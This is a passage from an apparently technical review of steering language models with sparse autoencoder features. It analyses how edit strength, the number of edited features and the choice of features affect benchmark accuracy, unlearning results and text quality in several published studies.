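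Rotation also avoids the increase in vector length that additive steering causes. But later layers normalize the vector, so a 14-degree rotation gives them nearly the same input as a perpendicular edit of 25% of the vector's length. A plateau in rotation experiments should therefore also appear under additive steering if the directions and layers are comparable.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations along SAE feature directions and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had a larger effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) looks for plateaus around activations built from SAE features and compares them with those around real activations. It also cites Lindsey's finding that setting an SAE feature to zero harmed the model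 significantly more than doubling its activation.

Lindsey's finding tests the square law. Doubling a feature with an activation of 4 moves the vector 4 units forward along the decoder direction, and removing the feature moves the vector 4 units back. The term ½Vα² gives the same loss for both edits. The large difference Lindsey found means other terms matter even for edits within a feature's natural range, possibly because doubling a feature leaves the set of active features unchanged, so the model may still process the activation as the same kind of input.

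None of this shows that the curve has a truly flat region. The "little change" on a plateau could come from a square law with a small V, because KL divergence follows a square law at first even if no layer corrects anything. An exactly flat region is impossible in most current models. Apart from rounding, their output is an analytic function of the strength, meaning one built from smooth operations such as exponentials and division. If such a function is constant over any range, it is constant everywhere. Correction by later layers can flatten the start of the curve, but some small effect remains.

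### How a score turns a steady decline into a sudden drop

Accuracy depends on the correct answer's lead, defined here as the log of the ratio of its probability to that of the best wrong answer. In the three-word example, "ice" starts with a lead of 4.5 over "sparkles" and loses 2 for each unit of strength. The lead shrinks steadily, but the model's first choice stays "ice" until the strength reaches 2.25, then switches to "sparkles".

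The lead varies between questions in a benchmark. For example, among 100 questions that a model answers correctly, 5 might have a lead of 1, 15 a lead of 3, 50 a lead of 5, 25 a lead of 7 and 5 a lead of 9. Suppose an edit of strength s reduces every lead by 0.055s².

| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
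| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 30% | 5% |

At a strength of 4, accuracy is still perfect, even though the model has already lost 0.9 of its average lead. Between 8 and 10, it loses half of its correct answers because half of the questions started with the same lead. Nothing special happens inside this invented model in that range. A curve like that of Claude 3 Sonnet or Phi-3 Mini could arise the same way.

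Long answers can produce a similar drop. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and the chance of an error at each step grows with the square of the strength. If that chance is 0.025% at a strength of 0.5, the model gets 98% of solutions right at that strength, 90% at 1, 67% at 2, 20% at 4 and almost none at 8. This may partly explain why Llama's GSM8K score collapsed before its MMLU score, though it can't explain why Phi-3 Mini lost more on MMLU.

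Sampling can also hide a gradual change in the intended effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become many times more probable and still be too rare to appear in a modest number of sampled texts. The measured effect therefore stays near zero at first and then seems to start suddenly, although the probabilities were already rising.

### How an average hides sharp changes

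Averaging over prompts can instead make sudden changes look gradual. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) recorded the lowest strength that changed the model's response to each prompt. They used dense vectors, scaled to length 1, that push a model toward refusing requests or, with the opposite sign, toward complying. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B, which has the same base model but public fine-tuning data.

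For their tests on harmless requests, Bodin and colleagues used three sets of 100 prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Alpaca contains ordinary instructions. The researchers increased the push toward refusal and had another language model label each response as a refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish. A prompt "flipped" at the lowest strength that produced a coherent refusal. The table gives the median flip strength for the vector built from all their candidate examples.

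| Prompts | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 1 | 2 |
| XSTest | 3 | 4 |
| Alpaca | 5 | 6 |

The added vector was 1.36 times as long as these nominal strengths in Tülu and 1.14 times as long in Llama, so the median Alpaca prompt flipped at a length of about 6.8 in both models. In Tülu, the median strength needed to flip ordinary instructions was five times that for OR-Bench, so an edit can make the model refuse many suspicious-looking requests while it still answers most ordinary ones.

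Suppose ten prompts switch to refusal at strengths of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The refusal rate is 20% at a strength of 1, then rises to 30%, 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% as the strength increases to 7. The average rises gradually even though each prompt switches abruptly at a single strength. The width of the average curve reflects how much the prompts differ and does not measure how sharply any one of them changes.

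The same could be true of a small loss on a benchmark. If a weak edit lowers a model's MMLU score by 2 points, the model may have become slightly less certain of every answer, or it may have lost the ability to answer only a few questions. The average score is the same in both cases. Even a weak edit would be harmful for someone who uses the model mainly for the kind of question it can no longer answer.

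However, the flips do not prove that individual prompts have real thresholds inside the model. Bodin and colleagues always took the most probable token and gave each response a single label, so a gradual change in probability would also end in a sudden flip. The labels also depend on the judge. A simple search for refusal phrases found refusals in 34% of the responses to the two sets of suspicious-looking requests, while the judge found them in 46%, so some prompts would have flipped at a different strength with the phrase search. The vector was also meant to cause flips toward refusal, and such a flip would reduce accuracy only if the prompt were a test question.

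### How to tell a real threshold from an artefact

A real threshold would be a strength at which the model's internal processing changes abruptly, so any sensitive measure would change there too. To look for one, a researcher needs to measure both the score and the probability of the correct answer to each question at closely spaced strengths.

| Measurement | Artefact of the score | Real threshold |
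|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct answer on one question | Shrinks steadily through the strength at which the answer changes | Falls abruptly at that strength |
| Questions with small and large initial leads | Those with large leads fail at higher strengths | If the whole model breaks down, both kinds fail at about the same strength |
| More closely spaced strengths | The lead changes a little at each step | Most of the change stays within one or two steps |
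| Disturbance in later layers | Grows steadily with the edit | Stays small up to the threshold, then grows quickly |

If differences in initial lead explain the drop, questions with larger leads should fail at higher strengths. In the invented benchmark, questions with a lead of 3 fail at a strength of 7.4, and those with a lead of 7 fail at 11.3. If both groups failed near 8 instead, differences in lead could not explain the drop. If the model has a separate threshold for each prompt, as the work on stable regions suggests, the researcher has to plot each prompt separately. Aligning the curves at each prompt's flip strength before averaging them would keep a sharp change visible.

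The growth of the loss is another clue to whether there is a threshold, but a loss that more than quadruples when the strength doubles isn't enough evidence. In the three-word example, the loss grew sixfold without a threshold. A loss on a single prompt that grows by a far larger factor over a narrow range of strengths would be convincing evidence, provided the range stays the same when the researcher changes the answer format or the scoring rule. Sudden failures to finish an answer, like those that Bhandari and Wade observed, need to be counted separately.

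O'Brien and colleagues report accuracy for each clamp value, which isn't enough to distinguish between two explanations for their Llama curves. The model may lose confidence smoothly, with the benchmark's scoring turning that loss into a sudden drop in accuracy, or later layers may correct weak edits but fail to correct strong ones.

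## What happens when several features are edited at once

When a researcher edits several features at one layer, the later layers receive only the sum of the edits. A joint edit can do more harm than a single one because that sum is a longer vector, or because the features depend on each other inside the model. Published experiments rarely separate these causes by including single edits of the same length as the joint edit. Only two studies appear to vary the number of edited SAE features and also report the effect on a general benchmark. Both study unlearning, the removal of a model's knowledge of a subject. The most careful comparison of joint and single edits measures damage to written answers on six prompts rather than benchmark scores.

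### The length of a joint edit

The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus twice the dot product of every pair. Suppose an edit adds α times each of K decoder directions of length 1. The squared lengths contribute Kα². There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes 2ρα², where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. The joint edit therefore moves the residual stream vector by

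α√(K + K(K − 1)ρ)

If the pairs have different cosines, ρ is their average. For perpendicular directions ρ is zero, and the distance is α√K.

| Features pushed | Distance if each push is 1, ρ = 0 | Distance if each push is 1, ρ = 0.1 | Push per feature that keeps the distance at 1, ρ = 0 | Push per feature that keeps the distance at 1, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
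| 50 | 7.1 | 17.2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

With two features, a cosine of 0.1 only raises the distance from 1.41 to 1.48. But 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and their small overlaps together account for most of the distance. Features that a researcher picks for the same topic may well overlap this much. An overlap between a feature that the edit raises and one that it lowers reduces the distance instead.

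The formula also suggests that spreading an edit across several features could do less damage than pushing one feature hard. Templeton and colleagues suspected that single features need unnaturally strong pushes because related features are normally active alongside them. Suppose one feature needs a push of 10 to change a behaviour, and ten perpendicular features each have the same effect on it per unit of push. Pushing all ten by 1 would have the same intended effect but move the vector by only 3.2. Under the square law for weak edits, the damage would fall to about a tenth. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the tenth-best feature usually changes the behaviour less than the best one does. Nobody appears to have tested this on a benchmark.

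### Features on the list and features edited at a token

K in the formula is the number of features the edit changes at one token. Additive steering changes every feature on the researcher's list at every token, but the conditional clamp of Farrell and colleagues changes only the listed features that are already active at a given token.

Farrell and colleagues selected features in a way that keeps the number of edits per token low on ordinary text. They compared how often each feature was active on text about hazardous biology and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active on more than a set share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the hazardous text. With a 1% threshold, editing 10 features makes at most 0.1 edits per Wikipedia token on average, and editing 50 makes at most 0.5. On a biology question, however, several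 of the selected features may be active at the same token. If three perpendicular features each have an activation of 5 there, clamping them to −20 changes each activation by 25 and moves the model's activation vector by about 43.

Under a conditional clamp, editing more features therefore changes more tokens and makes the change to the activations larger wherever several of those features occur together. Under additive steering, it makes the change larger at every token.

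### From one biology feature to fifty

Farrell and colleagues began with a single feature for evolution and natural selection, at layer 9 of the 18 layers of gemma-2b-it. They tested one question about antibiotic resistance in bats while lowering the feature's clamp value. Between 0 and −5, the model's answer hardly changed. Between −10 and −15, probability started to move from the correct answer, A, to a wrong one, C. By about −20, the model gave C a probability above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions stayed steady down to −30, so clamp values between about −20 and −30 removed the correct answer without visible harm elsewhere.

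However, the edit may not have erased the model's information about bats. The feature was active mainly on the text of option A, so the clamp disturbed the model's processing of the correct option. When Farrell and colleagues rearranged the four options, the edited model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders, while random guessing would give 18 wrong answers on average. With other features and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24.

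They then edited several features at once in gemma-2-2b-it, the newer model, using an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 features, of which about 59 were active at a time. They clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features on their list to −1, −10, −50 or −100. To measure unlearning, they used WMDP-bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on hazardous biology. They measured side effects by the increase in loss on web text and by accuracy on 300 MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging. Both accuracy tests used only questions that the unedited model answered reliably.

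Editing 10 features worked best on web text, adding less loss than editing 20 or 50. On the MMLU questions, the number of features made no clear difference. Farrell and colleagues published these results as charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

Ten features may do better than 20 or 50 because of which features the longer lists add, rather than because of the number edited. The list of 20 contains the best ten plus ten that are less often active on hazardous text, and the list of 50 goes further down the ranking. Longer lists are also more likely to include a harmful feature. Using a different selection method, Farrell and colleagues found that 3–5% of features often increased the loss enormously without helping the unlearning. That method estimated how much each active feature supported the correct answer over the wrong ones, then tested the 20 strongest at a clamp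 of −20. If 4% of the features on any list were harmful in this way, a list of 10 would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one, and a list of 50 would have an 87% chance. The average loss would then rise with the number of features even if no two features interacted.

Farrell and colleagues also used joint edits in a control that pushed the same tokens along random directions. The random directions produced far less unlearning than the biology directions in the newer Gemma model, but as much in the older one. Farrell and colleagues ran this control because Arditi and Chughtai had suggested that RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the residual stream. RMU fine-tunes a few layers so that the model's activations become scrambled on hazardous text but stay the same on other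 text.

Part of the WMDP-bio score also has little to do with biology. Of the 172 questions the older model answered reliably, it could answer 39 correctly from the options alone. Option length is one possible cue, since the longest option is correct in 42% of all the questions. A joint edit may lower the score on such questions by disturbing how the model compares options.

### Ten features that trigger one edit

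In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used the base version of the newer Gemma model and an SAE at layer 7. They selected features in much the same way but compared hazardous biology text with safe biology text instead of Wikipedia. They also required a feature to be far rarer on the safe text, with a threshold such as 0.01% of tokens.

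They combine unlearning and side effects in one score, which they call alignment:

alignment = R(MMLU) × (1 − R(WMDP-bio))

R is retention, capped at 1. A perfect edit would keep all of the model's ability on MMLU and none on WMDP-bio, and would score 1. An edit that destroyed both abilities, or did nothing, would score 0.

Khoriaty and colleagues compared alignment across different numbers of features and concluded that the best number is no higher than 50. They support this with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the runs and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. The test gave a statistic of 4.82 and a p-value of 0.027, which is close to the p-value that statistic would give for two groups, such as short and long feature lists. With three groups, it would give a p-value of 0.09. Even a significant result would show only that some groups differ, not where the best number lies.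 The test also assumes independent observations, but the runs share a model, a feature ranking and a set of questions. Because alignment combines two benchmarks, it can't show whether longer lists lowered MMLU accuracy or just failed to lower WMDP-bio accuracy further.

Their two editing methods use the selected features differently. Clamp Prime sets each selected feature to a negative value wherever its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. The best version clamped five features to −300, all related to viruses, epidemics or respiratory illness. (The published settings for this version list an ordinary clamp, which applies at any activation above zero, so it may have been the same operation Farrell and colleagues used.) Refusal Clamp uses the selected features only as triggers. If any of ten features activates above 0.05, it sets another feature, which an automatic labelling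 tool had linked to refusal, to −500.

The two methods therefore respond differently when several selected features are active. If the feature directions are perpendicular and we ignore the original activations, Clamp Prime moves the vector by 300 when one feature is active, 424 when two are, and 671 when all five are. Refusal Clamp moves it by 500 whether one trigger is active or all ten, because it edits only one feature, so listing it under "ten features" in a table would be misleading.

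| | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy, selected subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime, 5 features | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp, 10 triggers | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest alignment, but the differences are small. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error in WMDP-bio accuracy alone corresponds to about 0.04 on the alignment scale, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods. The MMLU scores come from 725 questions and have standard errors of about 1.8 points, so Clamp Prime's loss of 1.9 points could be partly noise. The MMLU retention figures are also about one point lower than the accuracies in the table imply. Khoriaty and colleagues chose the best setting of each method from a sweep, which tends to make every method look slightly better than it is.

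The larger MMLU loss under Refusal Clamp may come from the features that trigger it. The five extra features include one for cybersecurity threats, one for mental health and one for safety rules in public spaces, which could easily be active on MMLU questions about computer science or aging. Refusal Clamp's single push of −500 is also larger than Clamp Prime's push wherever only one or two features are active.

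Setting a refusal feature to a negative value makes the model fail biology questions, though one would expect it to make refusals rarer. A simpler explanation is that an edit this large disturbs the model at the chosen tokens, whatever the feature's label. This would match the result with random directions in the older Gemma model. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model to make it answer one hazardous question, it produced gibberish, as did the model trained with RMU.

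### Experiments that report only the best number

A standard test of SAE quality also varies the number of edited features, but it does not report the results for each number. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluate more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, one of which adapts the unlearning experiment of Farrell and colleagues. For that measure, they try different feature-selection thresholds, numbers of features and clamp values on each SAE. They keep only the runs with an MMLU accuracy above 99%, which must refer to questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, and report the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them.

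This is a sensible way to rank SAEs at a fixed level of side effects. But the results don't show how many features the best-scoring run edited or how quickly MMLU accuracy fell in the other runs. *AbsTopK* (2025), which tests an SAE design with both positive and negative activations, uses the same score and 99% limit.

Karvonen and colleagues explicitly vary the number of edited features in two other measures, setting 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 features to zero. They pass the edited SAE output to small classifiers instead of running the rest of the language model. One measure tests whether removing gender features stops a classifier from using gender to predict a person's profession. The other tests whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's classifier. The results can show how widely an SAE spreads a concept over its features, but not how the edits would affect the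 language model's answers on MMLU or GSM8K.

### Many features, small push

Editing more features can make steering more successful at first and then less so. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, started from a dense steering vector, subtracted the directions of irrelevant SAE features and added those of relevant ones. They tested different numbers of features in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on target behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The success rate was low with about five features or fewer, peaked at about 15 to 20 and then declined.

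Wang and colleagues average the relevant directions instead of summing them. The average of K perpendicular directions of length 1 has a length of 1/√K, which is 0.45 for 5 features, 0.22 for 20 and 0.14 for 50. If they kept the multiplier fixed, the decline when many features are edited could come from a weaker edit as well as from less relevant features. They also tested each behaviour on only 50 open-ended questions, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. They tracked the target behaviour and the entropy of the text, a measure of its variety, but not benchmark accuracy.

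In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) edited 20 features at once and found no measurable effect. They wanted Qwen 2.5 7B to recognise more medical emergencies in written case descriptions. The unedited model found 65 of 144 emergencies and missed 79. They clamped the 20 features most associated with emergencies to their average activation on the cases the model had classified correctly, and then to twice that level. Neither edit corrected a missed emergency or made a correct answer wrong. Editing 20 random features had no effect either.

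The edits were mild because they kept features near activation levels that occur naturally. Basu and colleagues also used an unusual SAE. They trained it on only 62,662 token activations, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, so twenty features are a tiny part of the representation. Because the result was exactly zero in all three conditions, it is also worth checking that the edits reached the later layers, for example by raising the strength until the text breaks down. Another edit did change answers on the same cases. A dense vector applied at a later layer, with a coefficient of 10, corrected 19 of the missed emergencies and made 4 correct answers wrong.

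### When a joint effect differs from the sum

The two-by-two layout measures the interaction between edits A and B as Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B), where Δ is the change from the unedited model's score. For accuracy, a negative value means that the two edits together do more harm than the sum of their separate losses.

Two edits can interact in the score even if the model doesn't link the two features. Suppose retention depends only on the distance s that the residual stream vector moves, and follows the curve R(s) = 1 / (1 + (s/8)^5.3). The two edits are perpendicular and equally long, so together they move the vector √2 times as far as either does alone.

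| Length of each edit | Change from one edit | Change from both edits | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 points | −0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 5 | −7.6 points | −34.2 points | −18.9 points |
| 8 | −50.0 points | −86.3 points | +13.7 points |
| 12 | −89.6 points | −98.2 points | +80.9 points |

The same pair of features has almost no interaction at an edit length of 2, a large negative one at 5 and a large positive one at 12. At 5, the second edit pushes the vector into the steep part of the curve. At 12, one edit alone removes nearly all of the model's performance, so the second can do little more damage. Researchers who tested only one length could conclude that the edits amplify each other's damage or that they reduce it, depending on the length they chose.

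Two equal, perpendicular edits double the squared distance produced by one. If damage grows with the square of the distance, it also doubles, so the edits do not interact. If damage grows faster than that, the two edits together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features together in Phi-3 Mini and measured MMLU losses that were close to the square law. The loss at a clamp of 6 was 2.4 times the loss at 4, compared with the 2.25 times that the square law predicts. They give no exact scores for each feature alone at those values, so the interaction between the two remains unknown.

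### Where real interactions come from

One source is overlap between directions. If two decoder directions have a positive cosine, pushing both the same way moves the vector further than √2 times a single push. For edits that depend on the features' activations, the overlap also has to occur in practice. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this with what they call effective interference:

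I = ρ × π × M

Here π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.4 that is active together on 0.1% of tokens, with M = 9, has an interference of 0.0036. A pair with a cosine of 0.05 that is active together on 20% of tokens, with M = 4, has an interference of 0.04, which is about eleven times as much even though the two features overlap less in direction.

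The measure describes how features combine in an SAE's reconstruction, and the main experiments used SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, without steering. It is still relevant to the choice of edit. A conditional clamp changes two features at once only where both are active, so even a large overlap between features that never occur together does no harm. Additive steering changes both at every token, even if they rarely occur together in real text. Costa and Tolooshams found that the most constrained SAE designs reduce overlap mainly among features that are active together. In such an SAE, the estimate α√K should be more accurate for conditional clamps than for additive edits.

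Perpendicular directions can interact too if they change the same predictions. In the simplified model behind the square law, two edits of strengths α and β on directions A and B add a loss of about

½α²V(A) + ½β²V(B) + αβC

The last term is the interaction between the two edits, where C is the covariance of their effects on the token scores, averaged over contexts. If both edits raise the scores of the same tokens, C is positive and the pair adds more loss than the two edits would add separately in total. If one edit raises the scores that the other lowers, C is negative and their effects partly cancel. C can be nonzero even when the decoder cosine is zero.

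Redundant features are another source of interaction. Suppose a model needs at least one of two features to answer 20% of the questions on a test. Removing one feature leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 20 points, so the interaction is −20. If the model instead needs both features for those questions, removing either one or both lowers the score by 20 points, so the interaction is +20.

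SAE training can create redundancy. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that might be active on 95% of such words and fail on the other 5%. The penalty on the number and size of activations encourages the SAE to represent those remaining words with more specific features, an effect called absorption. Setting only the main feature to zero would leave the rest of the concept in place, but a strong negative clamp can overwhelm what the other features contribute. This may be why a single biology feature changed an answer at −20 but not at zero.

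Later layers may also compensate for a single edit by correcting the disturbance or drawing on other information, in which case the measured loss from that edit will be small. A second edit can add more disturbance than those layers can correct, or remove the information they would have used. The joint loss would then be much larger than the sum of the two separate losses, even if the two features never occur together and have perpendicular directions.

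### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested joint edits in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, they chose three features related to philosophy of mind, the model's statements that it is only an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. They added the same multiple of each feature's direction at every token and collected 12 answers to each of six prompts. Three prompts asked what the model finds interesting, and the other three asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and the steps for changing a flat tyre.

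Setting any one feature to −500 left the answers to the three practical prompts intact, but at −1,000 each feature alone broke the engine explanation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested all three pairs at −500. Every pair broke the engine explanation, though most left the recipe and the tyre instructions readable. With all three features at −500, the recipe could still have a title, a difficulty level and an ingredient, but invented codes replaced much of the content. The engine explanation repeated "high-pressure" over and over.

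The results for the engine prompt line up with the total distance, which follows from the cosines between the directions.

| Edit | Distance moved | Engine explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one feature at −500 | 500 | Intact |
| Philosophy and AI statements at −500 | 701 | Broken |
| AI statements and wonder at −500 | 745 | Broken |
| Philosophy and wonder at −500 | 786 | Broken |
| All three at −500 | 956 | Broken |
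| Any one feature at −1,000 | 1,000 | Broken |

Two edits that were harmless alone did harm together, so the pairs show a combined-dose effect. They aren't evidence of a special link between the features, because the table would look the same if the engine explanation broke down at any distance above 600, whatever the direction. Single features at strengths between −700 and −790 would test this, but the published sweeps include no strengths between −500 and −1,000.

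The table below compares, for each of the three models, editing all three features at once with single-feature edits of roughly equal length. "Looping" also includes answers that were almost empty, and word variety is relative to the unedited model.

| Model and outcome | Three features | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar total length | Random direction, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
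| Qwen, raised: philosophy words in practical answers | 88.9% | 0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen, lowered: invented codes, all prompts | 9.7% | Not reported | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma, raised: looping in practical answers | 58.3% | 0% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama, lowered: looping in practical answers | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, raised: word variety in practical answers | 0.42 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

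At the same coefficient, the joint edit always looks far more powerful than the single one, but much of that difference disappears when the two edits are similar in length. In Qwen, a single feature at +500 put philosophy words into none of the practical answers, while the joint edit put them into 89%. Raising the single feature to +1,000 put them into 56%. In Llama, lowering one feature by the full length of the joint edit reduced word variety to 0.27, slightly below the joint edit's 0.30. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that in this case, combining features had no effect beyond making the edit longer.

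In the other rows, length may not explain the whole difference between joint and single edits. In Gemma, the single feature at +400 moved the vector further than the joint edit did (345) but caused less looping. Each figure rests on only 36 answers to three prompts, though, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence from Qwen is also thin, with invented codes in seven of 72 answers under the joint edit, four of them to the recipe prompt, and in one of 90 under the single feature. Random directions did much less damage than the joint edit in most rows, so length can't be the only cause, but this comparison can't show whether the damage came from combining features or from one harmful feature.

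Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret the Qwen result as compensation. In their account, the model draws on the other two sources of content when one is suppressed, but has only the format left when all three are. To test whether any three features would have the same effect, they selected five other sets of three from features that were active on the practical prompts, with nearly the same total length. None of the 360 answers contained the invented codes, but depending on the set, between 8% and 54% looped or were almost empty, compared with 4% for the original three. Edits this large damaged the text in every set, and the choice of features affected the kind of damage.

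## Why the same strength does more harm with some features and models

Two edits with the same stated strength can do very different amounts of harm. Sometimes one moves the residual stream vector further, because the same strength can correspond to different distances. Even when both move it equally far, one direction may disrupt the model's predictions more than the other, and an edit of a given size may harm one model more than another. Few experiments separate these causes, and most of those that do measure something other than benchmark scores.

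### Three reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* includes a small benchmark comparison of this kind. The researchers ranked the features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct by how much more active they were on worked math solutions than on general web text. They then steered the model with each of the top three features separately, at a strength of 2. The counts in the table assume the usual test sizes of 30 AIME problems and 198 GPQA Diamond questions, which fit the published percentages.

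| Edit | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% (8 correct) | 37.9% (75 correct) |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% (8) | 33.3% (66) |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% (3) | 20.2% (40) |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% (6) | 13.6% (27) |

GPQA has enough questions to show that the features differ. The gap between features 578 and 1053 is almost five times its standard error, even if we treat the two runs as independent. AIME is too small for such comparisons. The model solved two fewer problems there with feature 1053, and even the drop from eight to three is less than twice its standard error. Feature 0 did more harm than feature 1053 on AIME and less on GPQA, but both differences could be noise.

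Steering feature 578 may also have done harm. Its GPQA loss of 4.6 points is within the sampling error, but if the loss is real, the model lost about a third of its margin over guessing. The abstract describes the effects of steering as minimal, which fits feature 578 but not a drop of 24 points. After that drop, the model scored 13.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to give a valid answer to many questions.

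A strength of 2 means twice each feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts, so the three edits probably moved the vector by different distances. The three results may therefore depend as much on the distance as on the direction of each edit.

### Why a label is a poor guide

The selection method would label all three features "reasoning", yet their effects on GPQA differed widely. One reason may be that such features often respond to a solution's wording rather than its reasoning. When the researchers inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text, activation rose for 45 of the top 100 features at this layer. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 20 of the other 55. It generated non-reasoning text meant to activate each feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning meant to leave the feature inactive. It classified none of the 20 as tracking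 reasoning itself.

A feature that detects the word "wait" can separate reasoning from other text very well, because models often write "wait" before they correct themselves. Amplifying this feature may make the model write "wait" more often without making it better at finding mistakes.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why SAE training favours such cues. It represents an activation vector on a reasoning text as

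h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue. The vector g represents everything that varies from one solution to the next, spread over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular. A sparsity penalty of λ on the activations reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets coefficients smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose a = 1, b = 1, k − 1 = 100 and λ = 0.5. The cue has a coefficient of 1, which the penalty reduces to 0.75. The varied part is as large in total, but each of its 100 coefficients is typically only about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. By the theorem, at most 1.4% of its squared length survives on average. The SAE represents the cue but loses nearly all of the varied part, even though its dictionary contains every direction it needs.

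The theorem applies to an idealised SAE with a perfect dictionary, and it doesn't predict how much an edit will lower a benchmark score. But it helps explain why editing a feature may have quite different effects from those suggested by the text that activates it.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure separately what a feature responds to and what it does. Both of their scores start from the same list of 20 tokens, which they get with a technique called the logit lens. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the weights that the model uses to predict tokens, as if no layers came in between, and keep the tokens with the highest values.

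The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the researchers push the feature hard. They then take the best-placed token from the list and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 100 lowers the first factor by only 0.04%. The score is therefore almost the same as the gain in probability.

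Each feature is pushed by ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, rather than by a multiple of its own maximum. The decoder directions of these SAEs have length 1, so all features in a layer are pushed the same distance, and their scores differ because of their directions.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a normal sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at high strength it also repeated a single word. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score.

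Arad and colleagues tested selection by output score on AXBENCH, the comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues. AXBENCH rates the presence of the concept, the fluency of the text and how well it follows the instruction, and combines them into a score from 0 to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
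| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improved the score nearly threefold, but their baseline is the older published scores. Relative to their own rerun, the score improved by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts that belong to low-scoring features, while the published scores of the other methods cover all concepts. Part of the gain may come from dropping concepts that no feature in the SAE could steer well.

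A feature with a high output score does not necessarily do less harm. Under the square law for weak edits, the damage is ½Vα², where α is the edit's strength and V is the variance of its effect on the token scores at a strength of 1. If one feature changes every token score twice as much as another, it needs only half the strength for the same intended effect, but its V is four times as large, so the damage is the same. A feature does less harm for the same intended effect only if more of its influence falls on the target behaviour and less on everything else. AXBENCH's fluency and instruction ratings capture some of this difference, but Arad and colleagues did not measure accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU.

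### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tried to predict which features would cause side effects when edited, using only statistics available before any edit. The experiment covered 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and used two measures of side effects.

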